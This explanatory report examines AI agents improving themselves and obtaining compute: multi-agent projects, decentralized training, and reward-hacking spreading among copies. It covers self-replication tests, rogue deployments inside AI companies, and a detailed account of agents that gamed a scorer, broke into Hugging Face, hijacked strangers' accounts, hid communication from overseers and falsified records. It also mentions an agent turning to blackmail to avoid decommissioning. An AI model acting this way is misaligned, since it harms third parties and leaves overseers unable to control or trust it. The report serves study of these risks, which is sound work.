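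The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge may also have contributed indirectly. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumors that turned out to be about their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Partway through, the staff replaced the model behind the agents with a newer version. This is the closest public example of step three of the plan, in which all the copies adopt an upgrade while working on a shared job. But OpenAI had trained the new version separately, so the agents hadn't produced the improvement themselves.

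It is unclear how much the size of the group mattered. OpenAI hasn't reported what 1,000 agents would have achieved in the same time, and a hundredth of the full number was enough for Euler. The problem also suited a large group unusually well because the answer was easy to check. GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and the translation and check took 17 hours. Ten thousand agents working on a question without such a check would leave people with a huge number of plausible drafts to assess themselves.

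### Training a model on its own teamwork

The agents in both of these projects did not change their own weights. In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model produce the training data for their common successor. They used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. One copy coordinated a research task and assigned parts of it to others, such as preparing data or testing a trading strategy. The same model judged the results and revised the plan for dividing up the work. After several rounds, the researchers trained the model on the transcripts it had ranked highest (119 in the first cycle), then repeated the process with the new weights.

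To measure progress, they asked two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to compare results on three tasks that had played no part in the training. The judges preferred the new model to the original in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The gains on public benchmarks were much smaller:

| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (tasks solved) | 28.8% | 31.7% |
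| MLR-Bench (research papers, out of 10) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (share of checklist met) | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (data science, normalized score) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks solved) | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults repaired) | 62.6% | 61.1% |

Most of these changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The gain on MLR-Bench is larger, but it came mainly from finishing more papers. The model delivered 50 of 60, up from 31, while the average score of a delivered paper fell from 3.07 to 2.88. Better teamwork can't explain the gain, because none of the MLR-Bench runs used helper agents. The slight losses on the two programming benchmarks suggest that training on one kind of work can damage performance on another.

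One result points toward recursion in the strict sense. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out the plans that the model wrote after one cycle, then compared the results with those from the original model's own plans. The newer plans produced better results 64% of the time. The model had therefore become better at improving the group, although the training had only rewarded solving tasks. Two cycles are too few to tell whether this would continue.

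### Running copies is easier than training a model together

The first round of training in that experiment took six H100 chips about 19 hours. It only adjusted an existing model, though, and training a leading model from the beginning is a far larger job. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at most, and a realistic rate in training is around 40% of that. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a training run of 10^26 operations needs

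10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

With twenty of these chips, the shop would need about 400 years. The largest data centers of late 2025 held the equivalent of 300,000 H100s and could finish the run in ten days. Newer chips would need less time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* assumes 3.7 million recent Nvidia chips with a combined peak of 2 × 10^22 operations per second, of which training would use 30%. At that rate, the same run would take about 700,000 chip-days. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models needed a smaller run than this, but Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, was about five times the size.

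Someone with enough chips in total may still be unable to use them together. When many machines train one model, each processes different text and calculates how the model's weights should change. The machines must combine these changes before continuing, or their versions of the model drift apart. In a standard training run they exchange changes after every step, and for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, each set of changes is a very large file.

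Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long computers linked over the internet would take to train a model with 671 billion weights. Over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 megabits per second, each exchange of data between the computers would take about eight days. The training run needs 235,000 exchanges, which would take roughly 5,000 years. Dedicated cables inside a data center carry the same data many thousands of times faster.

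Agents that merely work together exchange text, which is far less data. At four bytes per token, everything that OpenAI's agents wrote about Navier–Stokes comes to about 520 gigabytes. Spread over 88 hours, that is 13 megabits per second, less than a quarter of the same home connection's capacity, so slow links would hardly have mattered. But each copy needs hardware with enough memory for the model, and most home computers don't have enough for a leading one.

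Some post-training can be partly spread across separate machines. When a model learns from rewards, much of the computing goes into generating attempts at a task, which separate machines can do without exchanging weights at every step. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 scattered machines to post-train a model with 32 billion weights. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

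### The largest training runs over the internet

Several companies have nevertheless pre-trained models on machines connected only by the internet. They make the machines work longer between exchanges and compress what they send, at some cost in quality. The runs below appear with a rough estimate of their size, based on the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text:

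| Training run | Weights | Tokens of text | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| Grok 4 (2025), in data centers | not public | not public | 5 × 10^26 |

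*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the internet runs by total compute. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips could join. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with up to 20 in each round. In each round the machines computed for 20 minutes and then needed only 70 seconds to combine their work. The resulting model did about as well as Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have enjoyed using the Covenant model in 2023 or 2024.

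Pluralis-8B came closer to the idea of pooling ordinary computers. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained it over 40 days at 63% of the efficiency of a data center. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that the company followed it in September with a test run of a 13-billion-weight model on 62.4 billion tokens, a smaller run in total. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the largest model by number of weights, with 100 billion. It covers an early pre-training run, which reached about 65% of the speed of a comparable data center.

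Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted this would happen, mainly because such projects would struggle to attract enough chips. The public figures for 2026 support that doubt, since Covenant-72B was less than twice the size of Consilience.

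A group of agents scattered over many ordinary machines could divide up research and adopt better scaffolds, and might post-train modest models, but no method demonstrated so far would let them train a leading model from scratch. A developer with its own data centers doesn't face this obstacle, although copies of its model still compete for the compute they need for experiments.

### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

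More machines also do little for a group that can't recognize its own mistakes. Suppose 21 copies of the shop's agent each judge whether a repair is correct, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about once in a thousand cases.

Now suppose that 15% of the faults come with a misleading error message that fools every copy. On the other faults, each copy errs independently about 6% of the time. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong in 15% of cases, or about 150 times as often as before. A standard formula for averaging related estimates gives the number of independent opinions that *n* copies are worth:

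n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the errors of two copies, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. In the example it is about 0.7, so 21 copies are equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent opinions, as are 10,000 copies.

The 15% figure is invented, and the real one will vary by task, but the problem has appeared in practice. R-Zero's majority answers, for instance, became less accurate over its three rounds. The reason, according to Lee and colleagues, is that the copies that write, judge and revise an answer all had the same training, so their feedback can reinforce an error instead of correcting it. Their own results show that self-judgment can still improve, since after two cycles the model's verdicts agreed with those of the stronger models 93% of the time, up from 73%. But the stronger models were language models too, and may make some of the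 same mistakes.

An outside check helps more than giving the copies different information or tools. Lean could verify each step of the Navier–Stokes proof, so nobody had to trust it just because thousands of agents agreed it was correct.

### How cheating spreads through a group

Copies can pass harmful tricks to each other through the same channels as useful ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents received programming problems with one faulty visible test that correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the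 wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, in which an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A single sentence explaining how acceptance worked apparently caused the increase, because agents working alone cheated about as often when given it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

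Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabeled, but 82% did when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

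Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of that gap may arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheaters and more cheating neighbors. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that exposure causes cheating.

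The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, but another study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were all of one kind, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. An accepted cheat showed agents a method that worked and suggested that cheating was allowed, and honest agents had no way to pass. Real projects usually offer an honest way to succeed, so cheating could be much rarer there.

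It is less clear how long the habit lasts. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39%, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. The weights stayed fixed in all these cases, so a new conversation could start without the habit. A loop that trains on its own accepted work, as Lee and colleagues' does, could build the cheat into the weights of every later copy, though Vaid leaves open whether that would happen.

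## Obtaining computers without permission: obstacles, tests and incidents

Agents usually get more computers from someone who has agreed to provide them. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested rented machines themselves, using the researchers' money. OpenAI's staff moved extra agents onto the Navier–Stokes problem when it began to look promising. In both cases an operator granted the compute and could take it back. A developer with its own data centers could carry out the entire fourth step of the plan this way.

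An agent takes compute when it runs something on a machine without the consent of whoever owns or pays for it. The machine may belong to a stranger or to the agent's own operator. If the shop lets its agent use one server and the agent rents ten more on the shop's account, it has taken compute without breaking into anything. An open-weight model also takes compute if someone tells it to spread across other people's computers, because that person can't consent for the owners.

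### Five obstacles

Programs that copy themselves onto other people's machines are far older than language models. In November 1988, a small program by the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris spread to several thousand computers, a sizable share of the internet at the time. A language model would be much harder to spread this way because, unlike Morris's program, it takes up a lot of space and usually needs special hardware.

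A language model needs its weights to run on another computer. An agent normally has no access to them, because the scaffold only exchanges text with the model. A closed model's weights are stored on the developer's servers, so making a full copy elsewhere would require stealing a very large file. An agent could instead run a second scaffold on another machine and keep sending requests to the developer's service, but the developer would still do all the inference and could stop it by closing the account. An open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle, because anyone can download its weights.

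The weights then need suitable hardware. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 72 billion weights needs at least two of them unless someone compresses it. A thousand hijacked laptops would be nearly useless for running a leading model.

Renting two chips at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour would cost about $35,000 a year, which the agent would have to earn or steal. It would also need an identity, since cloud companies often want to know who their customers are.

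A copy also has to keep running when machines restart, passwords change and credit runs out. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance per week of running into a problem it can't fix. It then lasts ten weeks on average, and the group grows only if the average copy starts more than one working replacement in that time. If defenders raise the weekly risk to 50%, the average copy lasts only two weeks. Detection can therefore limit the group's growth even if defenders never find all the copies at once.

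| Obstacle | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | On the developer's servers | Free to download |
| Hardware | Many data-center chips, unless the developer's service still does the inference | From one ordinary graphics card to many data-center chips, depending on size |
| Money and identity | Needed for new machines and for any new account with the developer | Needed for new machines |
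| Staying in operation | The developer can close accounts or withdraw the model | Each machine's owner has to act separately |
| Detection | The developer can monitor every request | Only the owners of machines and networks can notice |

Open-weight models face fewer of these obstacles. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, adds that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and that its developer can't repair a weakness in copies that others already have. Open-weight models are only slightly less capable than closed ones. In 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In about a year, anyone with the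 hardware may therefore be able to run a model that can do what only an unreleased model can do today.

### Early claims of self-replication

Researchers began testing for self-replication before agents were good at it. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test an early version. The team found it ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources by itself. The test became known mainly for an episode in which the model, with some help from the researchers, got a gig worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight.

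In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models had made separate working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90%. Critics objected that the researchers had removed nearly everything difficult. The weights were already on a machine that the agent controlled, the hardware was sufficient, and the instructions told the agent to replicate. The agent only had to copy some files and start a program, which an ordinary script can also do. The experiment showed that models of this size could handle the last technical step, including some troubleshooting, but not that they could obtain a machine to run on.

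In the same month, the research organization Apollo Research reported that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1, had sometimes copied a file that supposedly contained their weights to another server. The file was a dummy and the scenario was artificial. The researchers had given the models a goal, sometimes with an instruction to achieve it at all costs, and had left notes saying that they would be replaced. The results are some evidence of what models might try under pressure, but they don't show whether a real attempt would succeed.

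### RepliBench

RepliBench, which AISI released in 2025, includes some of what the Fudan experiment left out. Its 20 evaluations cover four parts of the process: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, replicating onto that compute and persisting there. One task requires the agent to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another requires it to buy compute from a cloud provider. The agent attempts these tasks separately in a controlled environment, so it never has to carry out the whole process.

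The latest published scores are in AISI's December 2025 report and cover 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep access to them. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and had seen no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

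An average of 60% on separate tasks says little about the chance of completing them all. If an agent succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time, and one failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four with a probability of

0.6^4 ≈ 0.13.

But if it could try each stage up to three times, its chance of passing each one would rise to 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%, and its chance of completing all four to about 77%. Its overall chance therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt alerts someone. RepliBench does not test this, although real replication would require an agent to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

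The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones, and they measure ability rather than inclination. The scores are more than a year old, and as of late October 2026 AISI had announced no newer replication scores on its blog. It had reported, however, that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete was doubling every few months. Current models would very probably score higher, and much of the gain would likely come in the later stages, which depend on long stretches of unsupervised technical work.

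### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent already working inside an AI company faces far fewer obstacles than one on the open internet, because the company already has the weights and the chips, and thousands of legitimate agents are running on them. A rogue deployment there might need only a share of the company's computers that nobody is tracking.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially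 in the following months.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. They could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided the results were easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

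METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, part of the evidence on motive, catalogs 44 cases in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both deception and going beyond the task. Some came close in severity to what a minimal rogue deployment would require. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The catalog can't show how common such behavior is. METR picked 18 of the cases from its own tests because they were interesting, and 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models, so the count partly reflects which company publishes most.

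METR discloses several limits of the exercise. Any company could have left without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. The companies could redact non-public information, and METR noted this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also depends on good relations with the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However, none of the companies had the right to approve the final report. A wish to please them is unlikely to explain the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. Missing information would matter more for the reassuring finding about robustness.

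### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a few months after METR's assessment, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a description of a software weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret code, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that normally block such work. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model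 that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other abilities. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks probably had no solution. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An agent with an impossible task and a budget for days of work had plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

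According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent left a request for help on the evening of July 8 in an internal service that the sandboxes shared for installing software. Other agents found it and replied, and they began using the service as a message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

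The agents soon divided the work. The agent that started the board was running out of budget, so it sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer became a main coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing a risky action or vetoing it. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment that would help only the others.

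Most of this work went into deceiving the automatic scorer. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they spent the following days trying to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

Some agents thought files stored at Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials for the site and shared them on the board. The break-in began early the next morning. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. In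 under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

The agents also used machines and accounts belonging to people with no connection to the test. One agent took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud company Modal's platform, and the group launched the attack from it. Modal said that its own platform had remained secure. The agents also stored files in a stranger's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. The list of known cases may be incomplete. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorized communication earlier in the year.

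### How OpenAI found out

No agent is known to have warned a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them.

Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Among the exceptions, one agent called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that this would be manipulating a person, even though the email would have come from a machine the group had already hijacked. Nearly all of the thousand agents were copies of one model, and copies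 tend to fail in the same way, so OpenAI had fewer independent chances of a warning than the number of agents suggests.

OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems had picked up signs of trouble well before the attack:

- **May 26:** Around this date, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
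- **July 5:** Agents had overloaded the shared software service, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and restricted what agents could do with it. It resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7.
- **July 13:** Hugging Face locked the agents out of its systems. It announced the break-in on July 16.
- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
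- **July 19:** Another alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own infrastructure.
- **July 20:** OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and told the company. It informed the public a day later.

More than three weeks passed between the June alert and the discovery, and the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The agents had mostly tried to hide their activity from the scorer and automatic security checks, and had made little effort to hide it from people. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Responders had identified the message board in June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped its significance in early July.

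### What the agents wanted

METR used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining during the busiest hour. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
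| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

As far as anyone has reported, no agent in the attack tried to train a successor, change its own weights or copy them to another machine. The agents did make the group more capable by building shared tools, a system for exchanging files and a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. This was a kind of self-improvement if "itself" can refer to a whole group of copies, but the agents did it to pass a test.

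Many agents sought infrastructure, and some of what they set up would have lasted. They installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept fetching new commands, and OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its own systems. The program and accounts gave the agents continuing access to other people's machines, which is part of what a system would need to spread. But the agents used the machines to attack, store files and relay traffic, not to run the model. Nobody has reported an agent seeking compute to keep itself running after the test.

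The agents still depended on OpenAI. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine. These included all eleven agents that the analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. But the material they had left behind survived. A later set of agents rediscovered the message board, and on July 19 agents running on a different unreleased model used leftover keys to regain administrator access. Apparently, a group can use shared notes to preserve much of what it has gained, without copying any weights.

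These conclusions depend on an investigation with serious limits. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed on seven questions with the company, and it set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the text explains any redaction important to the conclusions. Because most transcripts were very long, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. METR found no case of lying but couldn't rule it out. It also had no time to check the table of motives in detail.

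Still, the absence of any ambition beyond the test fits what OpenAI found about how the behavior developed. In past training runs, agents had sometimes earned rewards by breaking into parts of their environment that were off limits. This probing increased over one of the runs that contributed to the research model. The agents also first used the shared service as a message board during training, in May. Training had rewarded persistence and unauthorized shortcuts, and the agents then faced impossible tasks in the test, with long budgets and a way to communicate. Together, these are enough to explain the attack without assuming a hidden desire for power.

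OpenAI considers the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. In its preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and scaffold of OpenAI's commercial products. That makes similar behavior from a customer's agent much less likely, but companies often run research models without those protections. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last such warning.

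### How the attack compares with a rogue deployment

OpenAI had started all of these agents itself, so they had permission to run, but not to do what they did. Whether this counts as a rogue deployment depends on how strictly one reads METR's definition. Either way, the attack is a partial test of what METR concluded in the spring.

The conclusion about small rogue deployments now looks too cautious. Hundreds of agents worked together for days on a project that no human had approved, and OpenAI didn't understand what they were doing. They also went further in tampering with evidence than agents had in any case in METR's catalog. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications METR found were all small, obvious experiments, and it saw no sign that agents had managed to erase past entries. But METR's earlier assurance that routine monitoring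 could catch everything is now less certain.

The conclusion about robustness has held up better. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it stopped the test within a day. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, then found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29. A company with complete control of its data centers needed nine days to be sure everything was off, even though these agents weren't trying to avoid being shut down. If they had been running on strangers' machines under strangers' names, no single company could have been sure of shutting them all down.

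### Other incidents in 2026

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing. During a routine cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real people and organizations over a sustained period. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models.

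These cases involve at least three developers and a government institute, which weakens the idea that the July attack was purely the product of one unusual research model. But most of them also come from tests of hacking ability, in which agents have instructions to attack something and often have fewer safeguards than usual. They are therefore better evidence that agents overstep the boundaries of such tests than that agents doing ordinary work would break into other people's computers.

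METR's catalog covers a wider range of situations. It includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened during real use. The cases are hard to grade because the public descriptions are often brief. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

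## Whether goals and safeguards survive repeated self-modification

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could run experiments on the same models that had carried it out because their weights had not changed. But a system that keeps modifying itself produces a new version each round, and a safety test describes only the version tested.

A safeguard can be a line in the prompt, a permission check in the scaffold or a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a rewrite can damage any of them while improving something else. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that a system able to revise its own improvement procedure may also change how it tests, audits or undoes later updates. Earlier safety results are then weaker evidence that the system is safe, even if its ordinary behavior looks the same.

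### How small losses add up

Suppose that the shop's agent asks a person before it deletes customer data, and that each rewrite has a 1% chance of removing this safeguard. The risk compounds, as in Clark's example of a 99.9% accurate alignment method. The chance that the safeguard survives *n* rewrites is 0.99^n, which is 90% after 10 rewrites and 37% after 100.

This assumes that the losses are independent and that nobody corrects them. Correction helps a great deal. If the owner tests the agent after every rewrite, and the test has only a 10% chance of noticing a missing safeguard and restoring it, then the share of versions that have the safeguard settles at

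0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 91%,

however many rewrites follow. The safeguard would still be missing for about ten rounds each time it disappeared, which is long enough to delete a lot of data.

Selection can make a safeguard much less likely to last. Asking a person takes time, so a version that doesn't ask may score higher. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping the safeguard and the loop compares 30 rewrites per round, the chance that at least one has dropped it is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%. If such a version always won, the safeguard would have about a 5% chance of lasting ten rounds, compared with 90% if each round produced only one rewrite. One update to the weights might also weaken twenty trained safeguards at once, so having twenty gives less protection than it would if they failed independently.

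### Would a system protect its own goals?

The oldest reason for expecting goals to survive self-modification is that the system itself might protect them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent judges every action by its present goal, including changing that goal. An agent that loves books would refuse a modification that made it enjoy burning them, because its future self would then destroy what it now values. He also argued that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more computers, energy and money, so agents will tend to acquire them. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced agent unless its designers counteracted them.

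If Omohundro is right, a self-improving system would guard its goals carefully in step one of the plan and would pursue step four without being asked. This is good only if its goals are right to begin with, because it would also resist people who tried to correct mistaken ones.

An agent may want to preserve its goals without being able to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in 2013 in a paper on "tiling agents", which are agents that build successors like themselves. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action serves its goal. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses *T*. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true:

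if *T* proves φ, then φ (for every statement φ).

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. A consistent system *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it can already prove. The agent therefore has no general grounds for trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, and that successor can trust one that uses a still weaker system. If there were ten systems, each able to prove the next one sound, an agent that started with the strongest could have a line of nine successors before the process had to stop. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle, but each had drawbacks.

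The law professor Peter Salib saw this difficulty as a reason for some optimism. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib argued that people fear a more capable AI because they can't guarantee that its goals will match theirs, and that an AI would have the same reason to fear its successor. Until it had solved the alignment problem, it would be better off not building one. Omohundro thought that agents would want both to improve themselves and to preserve their goals, and on Salib's argument these two drives conflict. An AI might still take the risk if a rival were about to overtake it, or if it found its successor's goals easier to control than people find an AI's.

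All three arguments assume an agent with a stable goal that it consults before acting, which describes language models only in part. A model's goal can't be looked up in its weights, and its behavior varies with the role it takes on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where an AI can sabotage research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. It is hard to say which goal such a model would try to preserve.

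Omohundro's reasoning applies better once a prompt supplies a goal. In another of the fictional tests, an agent instructed to serve American interests learned that its operators planned to decommission it. It wrote in its reasoning that this would end its ability to serve those interests, and it turned to blackmail.

The assumption about proof fits current systems worst, because they rely on tests, which Löb's theorem doesn't affect. As for Salib's argument, current loops don't depend on whether the agent wants to improve itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an ordinary program started each rewrite, 80 times in a row. The reluctance Salib describes might matter more in a system that decides for itself whether to train new weights. A developer might welcome that reluctance or find it inconvenient, depending on the developer's plans.

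### Safety lost without an attacker

In current systems, whether a safeguard survives depends mostly on what the self-improvement loop rewards and what its updates happen to disturb. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of published self-improving systems before and after they improved. They found losses in safety whether a system changed its weights, memory, tools or workflow.

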